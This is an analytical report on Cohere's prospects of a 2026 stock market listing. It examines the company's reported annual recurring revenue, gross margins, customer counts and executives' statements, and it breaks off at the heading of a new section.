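# Cohere's prospects of a 2026 stock market listing after its $240 million revenue memo

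## Cohere, annual recurring revenue and going public

Cohere is a privately owned Toronto company that sells artificial intelligence models and software to businesses and governments. In February 2026, CNBC reported that Cohere had told investors in a memo that it reached about $240 million in annual recurring revenue in 2025 (amounts are in US dollars unless marked C$). The news revived talk of an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had already said in October 2025 that he hoped for a market debut "soon", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Rival Cohere Looking to IPO ‘Soon,’ CEO Gomez Says* (2025). A week after CNBC's report, Patience (2026), an analyst at the research firm Futurum, wrote in *Cohere’s Multilingual & Sovereign AI Moat Ahead of a 2026 IPO* that the company was looking toward a listing that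 year.

As of 6 December 2026 Cohere has not listed, and with less than four weeks of the year left, a 2026 debut looks very unlikely. Gomez told the *Wall Street Journal* in November that the timing was still uncertain, according to Rieger (2026) in *Anthropic tested the market. Will Cohere follow?*, a newsletter of the Canadian technology news site BetaKit. In the meantime Cohere has turned to private money. Dina (2026) reported in *‘Frontier fatalism’* that on 29 October the company announced the first part of a funding round that it hopes will total C$7 billion.

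### The company

Gomez, Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst founded Cohere in 2019. All three had studied computer science at the University of Toronto, according to the university's *AI company Cohere, founded by U of T alumni*. News reports usually describe them as former Google researchers. Gomez and seven others wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Frosst was among the first people Google hired for its Toronto AI laboratory, according to Sacra's *Cohere*, a profile by a private-company research firm.

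Cohere's main product is Command, a family of language models that businesses use to draft and summarise text or to answer questions about their documents. Cohere also sells models that search a company's files and rank the results, and one that transcribes speech. In May 2026 it released the weights of a newer model, Command A+, for anyone to download. According to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *拟融资334亿！英伟达投的大模型独角兽又融资，冲击加拿大史上最大单轮融资纪录* (2026), a compressed version needs only two of Nvidia's H100 chips, which makes it practical for a firm to run the model in its own server room.

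In 2025, Cohere launched North, a workplace platform that runs on its models. An employee describes a task in ordinary language, and North sets up an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in several steps, with access to the firm's documents and office software. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing power for AI, connected North to its customer support in 90 days. Its agents collect details from the customer, look up technical documents and help pass the case to an engineer. Cohere released North 2 on 5 October 2026, with memory that lasts between sessions and knowledge bases that colleagues can share.

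Cohere's customers include the Royal Bank of Canada, TD Bank, Bell Canada and Fujitsu. Many of them work under strict rules about where their data may go, and Cohere has built its sales pitch around meeting those rules. In the McKinsey interview *An AI platform tailored for the enterprise*, Gomez named data privacy as the first hurdle for businesses adopting AI, because staff who paste sensitive documents into a consumer chatbot may expose them. Cohere therefore offers to install its models on the customer's own machines or in a virtual private cloud, a walled-off portion of a cloud provider's data centre. Customers can also use the models through managed cloud services, where the provider runs the machines. Sacra puts the share of revenue from private deployments at about 85 percent, a figure that can include private clouds as well as hardware the customer owns.

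Governments also worry about depending on a foreign supplier. The industry calls the remedy sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country or organisation can run under its own control and law. In its October funding release, Cohere (2026) called itself a leading provider of it. The company's own location complicates that label slightly, since Bloomberg described it in 2025 as having joint headquarters in Toronto and San Francisco. A year later Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said that Cohere planned to keep its headquarters in Canada, as Dina noted.

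Private deployment also affects Cohere's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the product. Suppose a bank pays $1 million a year for a model. If the seller runs the model on rented chips that cost $500,000, its gross margin is 50 percent. If the bank supplies the chips and the seller spends $100,000 on installation and support, the margin is 90 percent. Francois Chadwick, who became Cohere's first chief financial officer in 2025, made this argument in BetaKit's *Cohere’s new CFO on carving out space in a crowded AI market*, saying that Cohere pays for the computing that trains its models but not the full cost of the computing its customers use. In the February memo, the company called its business model "capital-efficient" and reported an average gross margin of around 70 percent.

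However, gross margin usually excludes the cost of training new models, which AI companies book as research spending rather than as a direct cost of sales. A model maker can therefore have a high gross margin and still lose a great deal of money. Cohere's training costs also look likely to grow, which makes the description of it as a light user of capital less accurate now than it was in February. The company has agreed to invest about $1.2 billion in computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030, according to Dina, and Sacra regards its plans for long-term training capacity as a capital-intensive commitment.

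Cohere has few customers by industry standards. It counted 300 in October 2026. OpenAI had said almost a year earlier that more than a million businesses used its technology, and Anthropic had claimed over 300,000. The companies surely define a customer differently, but Cohere clearly depends on a few large contracts, and winning or losing one can noticeably change its total revenue.

### What annual recurring revenue measures

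Annual recurring revenue, or ARR, is the yearly value of the subscriptions and contracts running on a given day. Companies usually calculate it by multiplying one month's recurring revenue by twelve. For example, a firm with $20 million of recurring revenue in December would end the year with an ARR of $240 million, regardless of what it earned in earlier months.

Trailing revenue is a different quantity. It is the revenue a company has recognised under accounting rules over the past twelve months, and for a growing company it is lower than ARR, because the earlier months were smaller. If December's revenue is M and revenue has grown at a steady monthly rate g, the year's revenue is M × [1 + 1/(1+g) + 1/(1+g)² + … + 1/(1+g)¹¹]. For the imaginary firm, the gap depends heavily on how fast it grew:

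| Monthly growth | January revenue | December revenue | Revenue for the year | ARR in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20.0m | $20m | $240m | $240m |
| 2% | $16.1m | $20m | $216m | $240m |
| 5% | $11.7m | $20m | $186m | $240m |
| 10% | $7.0m | $20m | $150m | $240m |

Investors in young software companies like ARR because it reflects a firm's current size. A firm that has nearly tripled its monthly sales since January is bigger than its accounts for the year suggest. But ARR is a good guide to future revenue only if current sales last. If a customer worth $2 million a month leaves the imaginary firm on 1 January, ARR drops at once from $240 million to $216 million, and the firm will never collect the other $24 million included in the December figure.

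Neither American nor international accounting standards define ARR, so each company chooses what to include, and two honest companies with identical sales could publish quite different figures. A company may count a contract from the day it is signed or wait until the customer starts paying. It may leave out trial projects or treat them as if they will renew. Cohere must also decide how to count usage-based sales. Its large customers sign multi-year contracts, which are recurring on any definition, but developers can pay per million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes), and their bills may double one month and fall to zero the next.

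Annualised revenue is an even looser measure. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere to Offer Secondary Sale of Employee Shares* (2025) defines it as a projection of a company's sales over a year. Companies calculate it by scaling up sales from a recent month or quarter, and those sales need not recur. If a company annualised its December sales, for example, revenue from a one-off consulting project that month would be counted twelve times.

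Press coverage of Cohere has used annualised revenue and annual recurring revenue interchangeably. In October 2025 the company disclosed $150 million, which Bloomberg called annualised revenue. BetaKit's *Aidan Gomez says Cohere could IPO “soon” as company holds secondary sale* gave the same $150 million as annual recurring revenue, up from $100 million in May. But Reuters had reported the May figure as annualised revenue, according to BetaKit's *Cohere revenue reports paint mixed picture of growth*. *Cohere tells investors its revenues have hit US$240M rate* (Hemmadi, 2026) calls the February 2026 figure a "rate" in the headline and annual recurring revenue in the text. Readers who calculate a growth rate from these figures may be comparing different measures.

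Cohere's $200 million target for 2025 has been reported both as revenue and as ARR. A source told BetaKit in September 2025 that the company was on track to bring in $200 million in revenue that year. By February, CNBC and BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR* both described the $200 million as a target for ARR, which is much more plausible. If Cohere's sales were running at $150 million a year on 20 October, and had been lower before that, it had taken in at most about $120 million by then. To finish the year with $200 million of actual revenue, it would have needed to sell at a yearly rate of about $400 million for the last ten weeks, well above the $240 million rate that Cohere itself gave for the end of the year.

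The choice of measure also affects how investors compare valuations. They often use a revenue multiple, which is a company's valuation divided by its yearly revenue or ARR. BetaKit's September article divided Cohere's valuation at the time, $7 billion, by the expected $200 million and got 35. If the imaginary firm that grew 10 percent a month had a valuation of $7.2 billion, its multiple would be 30 using ARR and 48 using trailing revenue. Someone who compared its ARR multiple with a competitor's trailing multiple would conclude that the firm was cheap when it might not be.

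### Why a company lists, and how

One reason to go public is to raise capital. A listed company can sell new shares to many investors, and can do it again later. Cohere has so far been able to raise money privately, including from the Canadian government. That makes a listing less urgent, though a company that relies on a few large backers has to persuade the same people each time it needs money.

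A listing would also make it easier for shareholders to sell their shares for cash. Employees of young technology companies often take part of their pay in shares that they cannot easily sell. Cohere addressed some of this in October 2025 through a secondary sale, in which staff sold existing shares to outside investors and the company received no money. Early investors are harder to satisfy that way. Index Ventures led Cohere's first large funding round in 2021, and venture capital funds typically have about ten years to return money to their own investors. This pressure tends to grow over time, but it does not indicate which year Cohere will list.

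Companies also use listed shares to pay for acquisitions. The seller of a small business can look up the price of listed shares and sell them, but if it is paid in private shares, it has to trust the valuation from the last funding round. Cohere has also managed to buy companies without listed shares. Rieger counted four deals in 2026, all in Europe.

In return, a listed company gives up much of its privacy. Before an IPO it must publish a prospectus containing audited accounts and a description of the risks to the business, which competitors will read as closely as investors do. Cohere's risks would presumably include the copyright lawsuit that a group of news publishers, including Forbes and the *Toronto Star*, brought against it in 2025. Cohere denies the allegations. After the listing, the company would report results every quarter, and staff and customers could watch its share price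 every day. Gomez is aiming for profitability by 2029, so if Cohere listed well before then, it would probably have to report repeated quarterly losses to shareholders who can sell at any moment. A delayed government contract, which a private company can explain to its backers directly, might cut the share price by a tenth.

The process takes months. The company drafts the prospectus with its banks, lawyers and auditors and sends it to the securities regulator, which in the United States is the Securities and Exchange Commission. The company can submit this first draft confidentially, so that the regulator reviews it before the public sees it. The regulator replies with questions, and the company revises the draft, often several times. The company then publishes the prospectus, and its executives present the business to large investors and gauge demand. Based on those meetings, the company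 and its banks set the share price, and trading normally begins the next day. Because the early stages can be private, a company may have started the process before any prospectus is public.

Six kinds of evidence bear on whether and when Cohere will go public: the company's own figures, its leaders' statements, earlier software companies' revenue when they listed, the stock market's reception of other AI model makers, Cohere's conduct during 2026, and the rules and calendar that govern a listing.

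## The investor memo and Cohere's other reported figures

On 13 February 2026, CNBC reported on a memo it had seen, which Cohere had written for investors that month. CNBC reported that Cohere had reached $240 million in ARR, against a target of $200 million, and had grown by more than 50 percent quarter over quarter throughout 2025. Its average gross margin was around 70 percent, up a quarter of a percentage point from the year before. Cohere declined to comment on the figures to BetaKit or to The Logic, a Canadian business news site.

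The rest of what CNBC quoted is more promotional. Cohere wrote that its thesis was "clearly resonating in the market" and that its pipeline of unclosed deals kept growing in regulated industries. It said its "capital-efficient model" let it invest "more aggressively" in research and in winning customers. For 2026, it planned to expand in Europe and build out North, and it expected another year of "rapid growth". CNBC's story includes no numerical target for 2026.

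Cohere wrote the memo for current and potential investors and chose which figures to include. No auditor had to approve them, and CNBC then chose which parts to publish. Still, Cohere seems unlikely to have made the numbers up. Large investors in private companies usually have a right to see the accounts, and a company that lies to investors about its sales risks a fraud case whether or not it is listed. A generous definition of ARR is a more realistic concern.

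The larger problem is that CNBC's account of the memo gives no net loss, cash balance or rate of cash spending, and doesn't say how many customers renewed their contracts. An investor judging whether Cohere needs a listing, or could withstand one, would want those numbers more than the ARR.

### Reported revenue from 2023 to 2025

Reporters and analysts had published several earlier figures for Cohere's sales. Datamation's *Canadian AI Startup Cohere Hits $7B Valuation* gives an ARR of $13 million in late 2023, citing an unnamed analysis. The technology news site The Information reported that annualised revenue had reached $70 million at the start of 2025, more than triple its level in March 2024, which would put the March figure below about $23 million. Sacra's *Cohere at $150M ARR* gives a slightly lower estimate of $62 million for the end of 2024.

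In May 2025, Wang reported for Reuters in *AI firm Cohere doubles annualized revenue to $100 million on enterprise focus* that Cohere's annualised revenue was above $100 million, citing one person familiar with the matter. Wang linked the growth to Cohere's shift in the third quarter of 2024 to concentrating on private deployments for finance, healthcare and government.

| Date | Amount | Measure | Origin |
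|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | $13m | ARR | Unnamed analysis, via Datamation |
| End of 2024 | $62m | ARR | Estimate by Sacra |
| Start of 2025 | $70m | Annualised revenue | The Information |
| May 2025 | $100m | Annualised revenue | One unnamed person, via Wang |
| October 2025 | $150m | Reported under both names | Cohere |
| End of 2025 | $240m | ARR | Investor memo, via CNBC |

Cohere publicly disclosed only the October figure. Sacra also lists $150 million for October and $240 million for the end of the year, but those match what Cohere had disclosed or told investors, so they probably don't independently confirm Cohere's figures.

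The figures for the start of 2025 conflict. Cohere told Reuters in May that it had doubled its annualised revenue since the beginning of the year. If it had just passed $100 million, it must have started near $50 million, well short of The Information's $70 million. If it had started at $70 million and doubled, it would have been at $140 million in May and then hardly grown by October. The sources may have counted different things. January may also have been a weak month for customers who pay by usage, in which case an annualised figure would depend heavily on which month the source picked.

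### Testing the claim of 50 percent a quarter

A company that grows 50 percent in each of four quarters multiplies its sales by 1.5⁴, or about 5.06. To end 2025 at $240 million, Cohere would have had to begin it at about $47 million. For any other starting point, the average quarterly growth rate is

(ARR at the end ÷ ARR at the start)^(1/4) − 1.

Starting revenue of $70 million would mean growth of 36 percent a quarter, and Sacra's figure of $62 million would mean 40 percent. Only the $50 million implied by the Reuters report comes close to the memo's growth rate, at 48 percent. On any of these figures, Cohere's revenue grew to between 3.4 and 4.8 times its starting level in a year, which is very fast for a company selling to banks and governments. Hemmadi noted that Cohere still grew more slowly, and from a lower total, than Mistral or Anthropic, which also sell models to businesses.

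The word "throughout" is harder to reconcile with the public figures. Cohere's ARR rose from $100 million in mid-May to the $150 million it disclosed on 20 October. If the October figure dates from the end of September, ARR grew about 31 percent a quarter over that period. Cohere then added $90 million in three months, more than its entire ARR at the start of the year, to reach $240 million. If the figure was current on 20 October, it added the $90 million in ten weeks.

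A jump like that is possible. Large organisations often sign contracts before their budget year closes, and a supplier with few customers can gain tens of millions from two or three deals. The jump would also be easier if Cohere counts contracts from the day they are signed.

The 50 percent may also refer to something other than ARR. CNBC did not report which quantity had grown, though Hemmadi described it as sales. It could be new bookings, the value of the contracts a company signs in a given period. If Cohere began the year with $66 million of ARR, midway between the estimates from Sacra and The Information, and added 50 percent more new ARR each quarter than in the previous one, then to end the year at $240 million it would have had to add about $21 million, $32 million, $48 million and $72 million.

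| | Start of 2025 | Mid-May | End of September | End of December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARR grows 50% a quarter | $47m | $87m | $160m | $240m |
| New ARR grows 50% a quarter | $66m | $103m | $168m | $240m |
| Reported | $50m to $70m | $100m | $150m (disclosed in October) | $240m |

The bookings version fits the figures for the start of the year and May better, but it overshoots the autumn figure by slightly more. Nobody outside Cohere and its investors knows which quantity the memo described. The headline ARR figures support a growth rate nearer 40 percent a quarter, so an investor should probably not treat 50 percent as Cohere's established rate.

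Cohere has not published its actual revenue for 2025, but the same figures allow a rough estimate. If ARR rose steadily between the reported points, it averaged about $120 million over the year, so Cohere would have taken in about that much, half the $240 million in the headlines. This assumes that customers were already paying for everything Cohere counted. If some were not, revenue was lower.

### Growth since the memo

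Cohere next reported on its growth on 29 October 2026, when it announced its funding round. Dina reported that ARR had risen by more than 165 percent in the year to the end of September. Cohere gave only a percentage, so the dollar amount depends on its ARR in September 2025. ARR in September 2026 comes to about $400 million if the base is the $150 million Cohere disclosed in October 2025. This inference is fairly sensitive to the base, since $140 million gives about $370 million and $160 million gives about $425 million.

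On the central estimate, Cohere grew by about 18 percent a quarter in the first nine months of 2026, with a range of 16 to 21 percent. That is roughly half its 2025 rate, but it would still nearly double sales in a year. In dollars, Cohere added slightly more per quarter than its 2025 average, about $53 million against $43 million to $48 million. If it kept growing at 18 percent, it would finish 2026 with an ARR of about $470 million.

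The 165 percent figure overstates Cohere's recent pace because the twelve months it covers include the final quarter of 2025. Cohere added roughly $250 million over those months, about $90 million of it in that quarter, before it sent the memo. The next yearly growth rate Cohere reports will no longer include that quarter and will probably be much lower, even if business continues as before. Slowing growth would be awkward to show to new shareholders, so Cohere might prefer to list while the higher figure is current, if it can choose the timing.

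The September ARR probably excludes revenue from Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, and Aisle, a Czech cybersecurity startup, because a buyer normally counts another company's revenue only once the deal closes. Sacra dates the announcement of Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha to April 2026, but Cohere was still in the "final steps" of the purchase on 29 October, according to BetaKit's *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (2026). Cohere bought Aisle in October. But Cohere sets its own definition of ARR, so it could have raised the total by including contracts from a pending merger without breaking any accounting rule.

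### The count of 300 customers

In the same announcement, Cohere said its customer count had grown 20-fold in a year, to 300. That implies about 15 customers in the autumn of 2025, and it is hard to believe that so few included everyone who paid it. Sacra alone lists Oracle, Fujitsu, the Royal Bank of Canada, LG and Notion as large customers with multi-year contracts, and there must also be far more than a handful of developers who pay by the token.

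The average contract size also looks odd. If 15 customers accounted for $150 million of ARR, they paid an average of $10 million a year each. A year later, with about $400 million of ARR, 300 customers would have paid an average of $1.3 million. Cohere may have begun selling much smaller contracts, but that alone doesn't seem enough to explain a fall of almost 90 percent. More likely, the customer count leaves out some customers who contribute to ARR.

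Cohere might be counting only organisations that use North. The platform was new in the autumn of 2025, so it would have had few customers then and could easily have had 20 times as many a year later. Sacra attributes the past year's growth to new customers and to larger contracts with existing ones after the launch, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it. Cohere could also be counting only contracts above a certain size.

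If the 300 are mostly North customers, the number is a good sign for the product, because a new platform would have gone from almost no customers to a list that includes banks, the accounting firm PwC and the German submarine builder TKMS in about a year. It would be much weaker evidence that Cohere depends less on its biggest contracts. To judge that, an investor would need to know the share of revenue from the top five or ten customers.

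### Earlier forecasts

Cohere has a mixed record of predicting its own sales. In a 2023 pitch deck for investors, it projected $444.3 million in annualised revenue by December 2024. According to BetaKit, The Information obtained the deck and reported in May 2025 that Cohere had fallen 85 percent short. The estimates of $62 million and $70 million for around the start of 2025 are both consistent with that shortfall.

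The forecast was far too optimistic. If Datamation's figure for late 2023 is right, Cohere would have needed to multiply its ARR by 34 in about a year. Josh Gartner, Cohere's head of communications, told The Information that the company was now seeing the growth it had anticipated, "albeit slightly later than originally expected". By the estimates above, Cohere's ARR was still below $444 million in September 2026. At 18 percent growth a quarter, it would have passed that figure around the end of November, almost two years late.

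Cohere beat its $200 million target for 2025 by 20 percent, though that target was less than half of what it had once forecast for 2024. This is an improvement, but how much credit Cohere deserves depends partly on when it set the target, which is unclear. A target set in January would have been a serious test, unlike one set in September, when most of the year's contracts would already have been signed.

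This record matters more for a company that wants to list than for one that stays private. Cohere's backers kept investing after the 2024 shortfall, and one of them, Jordan Jacobs of Radical Ventures, publicly celebrated the $100 million milestone a few months later. Shareholders in a listed company would have sold. Software companies have lost a third of their market value in a day over far smaller misses. Executives therefore generally want to be confident of the next few quarters before they go public, and Cohere is known to have beaten its target in only one year.

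### Gross margin and the cost of computing

In the memo, Cohere reported that its gross margin rose only slightly, from about 69.75 percent to 70 percent, in a year when ARR more than tripled. The direct cost of serving customers must therefore have grown at nearly the same rate as revenue. Cohere spent about $30 on delivery for every extra $100 it brought in, about the same as the year before. Software companies usually hope their margins will widen as sales grow, because supplying another copy of a program costs almost nothing.

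Cohere presented this as a strength. It told investors that by "scaling compute resources proportionally to customer demand", it stayed "insulated from the speculative excesses" of the AI market, meaning that it does not rent large numbers of chips in the hope of finding customers later. Customers also bear much of the cost of computing, as Chadwick argued. According to Hemmadi, Gomez has pointed out that Cohere has no consumer app. A consumer chatbot can have hundreds of millions of free users, and its owner pays a little for every question they ask.

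Delivery still takes 30 percent of Cohere's revenue, which is hard to explain if customers pay for the computing. Some of that must go on the models Cohere hosts itself, but Sacra estimates that only about 15 percent of revenue comes from outside private deployments. If that 15 percent earned a gross margin of only 50 percent, private deployments would need a margin of about 74 percent to bring the average up to 70, and would still cost Cohere 26 cents per dollar of sales. Much of that is probably labour, since someone has to install the models in a bank's own data centre, connect them to its systems and keep them running. If so, Cohere's margin may rise once its engineers can reuse what they built for earlier customers, but it has not risen much yet.

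Gomez told The Information that Cohere's gross margins were "much closer to traditional software sales" than to those of the bigger AI developers, but he didn't give a number. The 70 percent margin in the memo roughly supports him, since mature software companies tend to report between 75 and 85 percent. Sacra puts the margin of Jasper and Copy.ai, two startups that resold text from OpenAI's models, at about 60 percent.

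A 70 percent margin on about $120 million of revenue would have left Cohere with about $84 million in 2025 to pay for research, sales staff, training new models and all its other expenses. Datamation reported that Cohere had doubled its workforce to 500 in 2024. If employees cost an average of $200,000 a year, a cautious guess for AI researchers, payroll alone would have come to $100 million. Some of that pays for support engineers and is already counted in the direct costs. Even so, Cohere almost certainly made a loss in 2025, and Gomez's own target date for profitability is still years away.

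Spending is also set to rise. On 5 November 2026 Cohere announced that an investment programme it began in Canada in 2024 would deliver more than C$4 billion in research and AI infrastructure through 2031 and create more than 1,500 jobs. At that autumn's exchange rate this is about $2.9 billion, or $360 million a year if spread evenly over eight years. Cohere's gross profit in the year to September 2026 was probably around $200 million, assuming its margin held at 70 percent and revenue followed the ARR estimates. Others may cover part of this spending, as the federal government did in December 2024 when it awarded Cohere C$240 million towards a data centre.

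Cohere will have to pay for its share of the new computing capacity even if demand is lower than expected, so it is less protected than it told investors in February. It will need outside money for years, from private backers or the stock market, unless its gross profit grows several times over.

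## What Cohere's leaders have said about listing

Cohere's leaders have said little in public about a stock market listing, and nearly all of it has come from Gomez. He discussed a listing at a conference in London in October 2025 and again with the *Wall Street Journal* in November 2026. He doesn't appear to have named a year either time.

Gomez had already rejected selling the company, the other usual way for a startup's backers to cash out. At a Toronto Tech Week event in June 2025, he said Cohere was not entertaining takeover offers. "Acquisition is failure," he said, because it would end the process of building the company (Hemmadi, 2025, *Cohere is “not for sale,” Gomez says*). A founder who turns down buyers and has venture investors to repay will probably have to list eventually, though plenty of founders have ruled out a sale and later sold.

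### Gomez in London, October 2025

On 21 October 2025, Lynn Doan of Bloomberg interviewed Gomez on stage at the Bloomberg Tech conference in London. According to BetaKit, he first told her that he didn't know when Cohere would go public, then held up crossed fingers and said he didn't want to "jinx" it. BetaKit printed his second answer, the most quoted statement about Cohere's listing, as "I think [we'll IPO] soon", and supplied the words in brackets itself.

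BetaKit and Bloomberg Law both show Gomez hedging, but they present his remarks in a different order. In BetaKit's version, he begins cautiously and grows more confident. Bloomberg Law places "But I don't want to jinx it" after his case for a listing, so the caution qualifies what he has just said.

He argued that investors would be excited by a "pure play" AI stock, meaning shares in a company that does nothing else. At the time, he said, they were investing "by proxy through hyperscalers", the large cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. An investor in Microsoft, for example, also buys into office software and games. His argument depends largely on pure plays being scarce, and it was stronger in 2025, when Bloomberg expected Cohere's IPO to be among the first by an AI model maker. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave investors a much larger pure play, so Cohere would now need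 to show why they should own a second one. The obvious reason it could offer is its focus on sovereign AI.

Gomez also told Doan that he expected Cohere to make a profit before 2029. PYMNTS's *Enterprise-Focused AI Startup Cohere Aims to Launch IPO ‘Soon’* gives the same date, and Kutuzov, writing for the investment news site Oninvest, quotes Bloomberg's report that he expected it "sooner" than 2029. In February 2026, BetaKit wrote "by 2029", which some readers would take to include 2029 itself. None of these articles specifies which kind of profit he meant. Young technology companies often publish an adjusted profit that leaves out the cost of paying staff in shares, and they can reach it years before they make a profit under accounting rules.

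He based the forecast on Cohere's way of deploying its models and on "very high margins", and said that many competitors were losing money on each customer. But he made it a year before Cohere committed to a large computing investment in Canada, which makes the target harder to reach unless others pay for much of that investment.

In the published accounts, Gomez offered a "clear path to profitability" as a reason for investors to buy the shares, but did not make profit a condition of listing. This suggests he was willing to list while Cohere was still losing money, so the profit forecast doesn't rule out a listing in 2026 or 2027.

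### Where Cohere would list

Doan pressed Gomez on whether he would consider London. Gomez, who lives in Britain and whose mother comes from there, said he would entertain an offer to list on a UK exchange. He said the "core constraint" was access to capital, and that if the capital existed, Cohere would be "rational economic actors and list wherever".

That answer doesn't rule out any large exchange, and Cohere's sales don't strongly favor a listing in any one country either. According to BetaKit, Gomez said in London that the United States had supplied 80 percent of revenue the year before but that most of it now came from elsewhere. A month earlier, at the ALL IN AI conference in Montréal, he said 85 to 90 percent came from outside Canada, BetaKit reported. Canadian customers therefore provided at most 15 percent of revenue, so Cohere would need a reason other than customer location to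 list in Toronto.

Politics may now give Cohere a reason to care where it lists. When it announced its merger with Aleph Alpha in April 2026, Cohere said it would remain Canadian-owned and keep its headquarters in Canada (Hemmadi, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to merge in sovereign AI push*). It could list abroad and still keep its headquarters in Canada, as Shopify has done. Shopify is based in Ottawa and has long traded in both Toronto and New York. Staying Canadian-owned would be harder, because a company that sells new shares in New York can't stop Americans from buying most of them, and its existing shareholders can sell abroad afterwards. Cohere could give some shares extra votes so that control stayed in Canada, or it could list in Toronto as well. Gomez said "wherever" before Cohere made these commitments, and he would probably answer more carefully today.

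### How "soon" became 2026

Reporters began to strengthen Gomez's remark on the day he made it. Bloomberg wrote that Cohere "hopes" to make its debut soon. Within hours, Investing.com cited Bloomberg's story in *Cohere CEO says AI startup aims for IPO ’soon’* (2025) but wrote that Cohere "is planning to go public", although the company had given no new information.

Two weeks later, a stock columnist made the first guess at a date. In *Cohere's IPO Coming Soon?*, published in the Canadian edition of The Motley Fool, Frenette (2025) wrote that an IPO could come "perhaps in the early part of 2026". He qualified this with "if and once" it happened, and he cited no source for the date.

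Gomez met reporters again on 5 December 2025. Jones (2025), in *Cohere on ‘the right side’ of the AI bubble, CEO says*, quotes him as saying that a company's exposure to a crash depended on how far ahead it was building data centres and on what assumptions. He said Cohere had stayed out of much of what was feeding fears of a bubble. Jones pointed out that Cohere's smaller bets would also bring smaller gains if no crash came. Gomez's remarks would suit a presentation to stock market investors, but Jones's story doesn't mention a listing.

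CNBC's story on the investor memo quotes nothing from it about going public. CNBC itself connected the $240 million to a listing by noting that the memo "comes after" Gomez's October remark. It added that OpenAI and Anthropic were also weighing IPOs, according to people familiar with their thinking. The memo may have discussed a listing in a passage that CNBC left out, but a reporter who found a target date in it would almost certainly have led with that date.

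Other outlets linked Cohere's year more directly to a listing. TechCrunch wrote in a headline that the year "sets stage for IPO", but the article treated a listing as a possibility. BetaKit was more careful, writing that the company "flirts with an eventual public offering".

A week after the CNBC story, Patience put the year in a headline and wrote that Cohere was "clearly preparing for an IPO". He gave three pieces of evidence:

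- Cohere had hired Chadwick as finance chief. Patience credited him with having taken Uber public, while Cohere's own announcement, which PYMNTS quotes, claimed only "a leadership role" in that IPO.
- It had hired Joelle Pineau from Meta as chief AI officer.
- Gomez had said in October that an IPO was coming "soon".

Pineau's appointment has little to do with a listing, since Cohere would want a senior researcher whether or not it went public. Chadwick's is better evidence that Cohere wanted to be able to list, but companies often make such hires years in advance, so it fits a listing in 2028 as well as one in 2026. The word "soon" is therefore the only support for 2026. Futurum discloses that it does business with companies mentioned in the article, but Patience doesn't claim private knowledge of Cohere's plans.

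Patience also advised readers to look for a final private funding round before the IPO, which would narrow the valuation gap between Cohere and its rivals. The October 2026 round fits that description, so he may prove right that an IPO would follow such a round, though almost certainly not in the year he expected.

### Statements from March to November 2026

Gomez stayed in the news through the spring and summer, mostly for his comments on sovereign AI. In June, after the US government moved to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos model, he told *Fortune* that renting AI was "a national security risk". He wanted democracies to concentrate their money on a few suppliers, saying, "We have to back champions and not spread our bets" (Nolan, 2026, *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*).

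Nolan's article doesn't mention an IPO, but this argument is relevant to one. In London, Gomez had said capital was the main constraint on where Cohere listed. By June he was arguing that governments should supply it. In October the Canadian government agreed to invest up to $1.14 billion, which reduced Cohere's need to raise money on the stock market.

On 16 September he was on stage with another Bloomberg journalist, Rachel Metz, at ALL IN. BetaKit's *Aidan Gomez says Cohere won’t get into the business of making chips* (2026) focuses on Cohere's decision not to design its own chips and reports no comment about a listing. It also mentions that Cohere was reportedly close to raising $2 billion to $3 billion privately. When Cohere announced the round six weeks later, it declined to say how much investors had already committed. Chadwick told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of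 it", according to Dina.

Neither Chadwick nor Frosst appears to have said publicly, in those months or earlier, when Cohere might list. Chadwick's silence is more notable because a finance chief normally runs IPO preparations.

In November Gomez told the *Wall Street Journal* that the timing of a listing was still uncertain, according to Rieger. She thought Cohere was likely in no rush, given its new government money and a fall in technology shares.

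Rieger, writing on 23 November, dates the interview only to "earlier this month". Anthropic had begun trading on the 19th, so Gomez probably spoke before he knew how investors would receive a large AI model maker. He then congratulated Anthropic on X, writing that "a very successful IPO is good for everyone", and hoped it would change its strategy to support "a healthy community of competitors". He evidently thinks a rival's success helps Cohere, perhaps by making investors more willing to buy AI shares, but he gave no sign that Cohere would follow.

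### How far to trust these statements

Executives of private companies gain from keeping a listing in view. Staff will accept more of their pay in shares if they expect to be able to sell them. Investors will also pay more for shares they can sell earlier. Suppose an investor expects a share to fetch $100 at the IPO and wants a return of 25 percent a year. The most the investor should pay today is

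$100 ÷ 1.25^t,

where t is the number of years until the listing. That is $80 if the IPO is a year away and about $41 if it is four years away. A growing company's shares might be worth more by the fourth year, which would narrow the gap, but an early listing is still attractive to anyone who wants their money back.

Gomez had an immediate reason to encourage that expectation. Bloomberg Law reported that Cohere announced its secondary sale on 20 October 2025, the day before he spoke in London. Outside investors were deciding what to pay for Cohere shares in the same week that its chief executive said "soon". He may have been sincere, but "soon" set no deadline, so he could repeat it a year later without contradicting himself.

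Cohere's leaders made no reported comments about a listing between March and October 2026, and their silence is harder to interpret. American law restricts how a company may promote its shares before it files for an IPO, and the regulator can treat an enthusiastic interview as an illegal offer. Lawyers therefore usually tell executives to stop talking about a listing once serious preparation begins. When *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders just before the company's 2004 IPO, Google had to add the interview to its prospectus. Cohere's leaders may have been silent because the company was drafting a prospectus, or because they were busy with a merger and a funding round. Gomez's regular interviews are only slight evidence for the second explanation, because a company may keep up its ordinary publicity while it prepares to list.

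His November remark deserves more weight than "soon" because it made a listing sound less certain, when an executive trying to raise a private valuation would want it to sound more certain. It is also modest evidence that no IPO was imminent, since lawyers with a draft prospectus under review would probably have preferred him to decline the question. But most of the private round had already closed by then, so he had less to gain from talking up a listing.

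It is also close to his first answer in London, that he didn't know when Cohere would go public. His position may have changed much less over those thirteen months than the headlines suggest.

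## How much revenue software companies had when they listed

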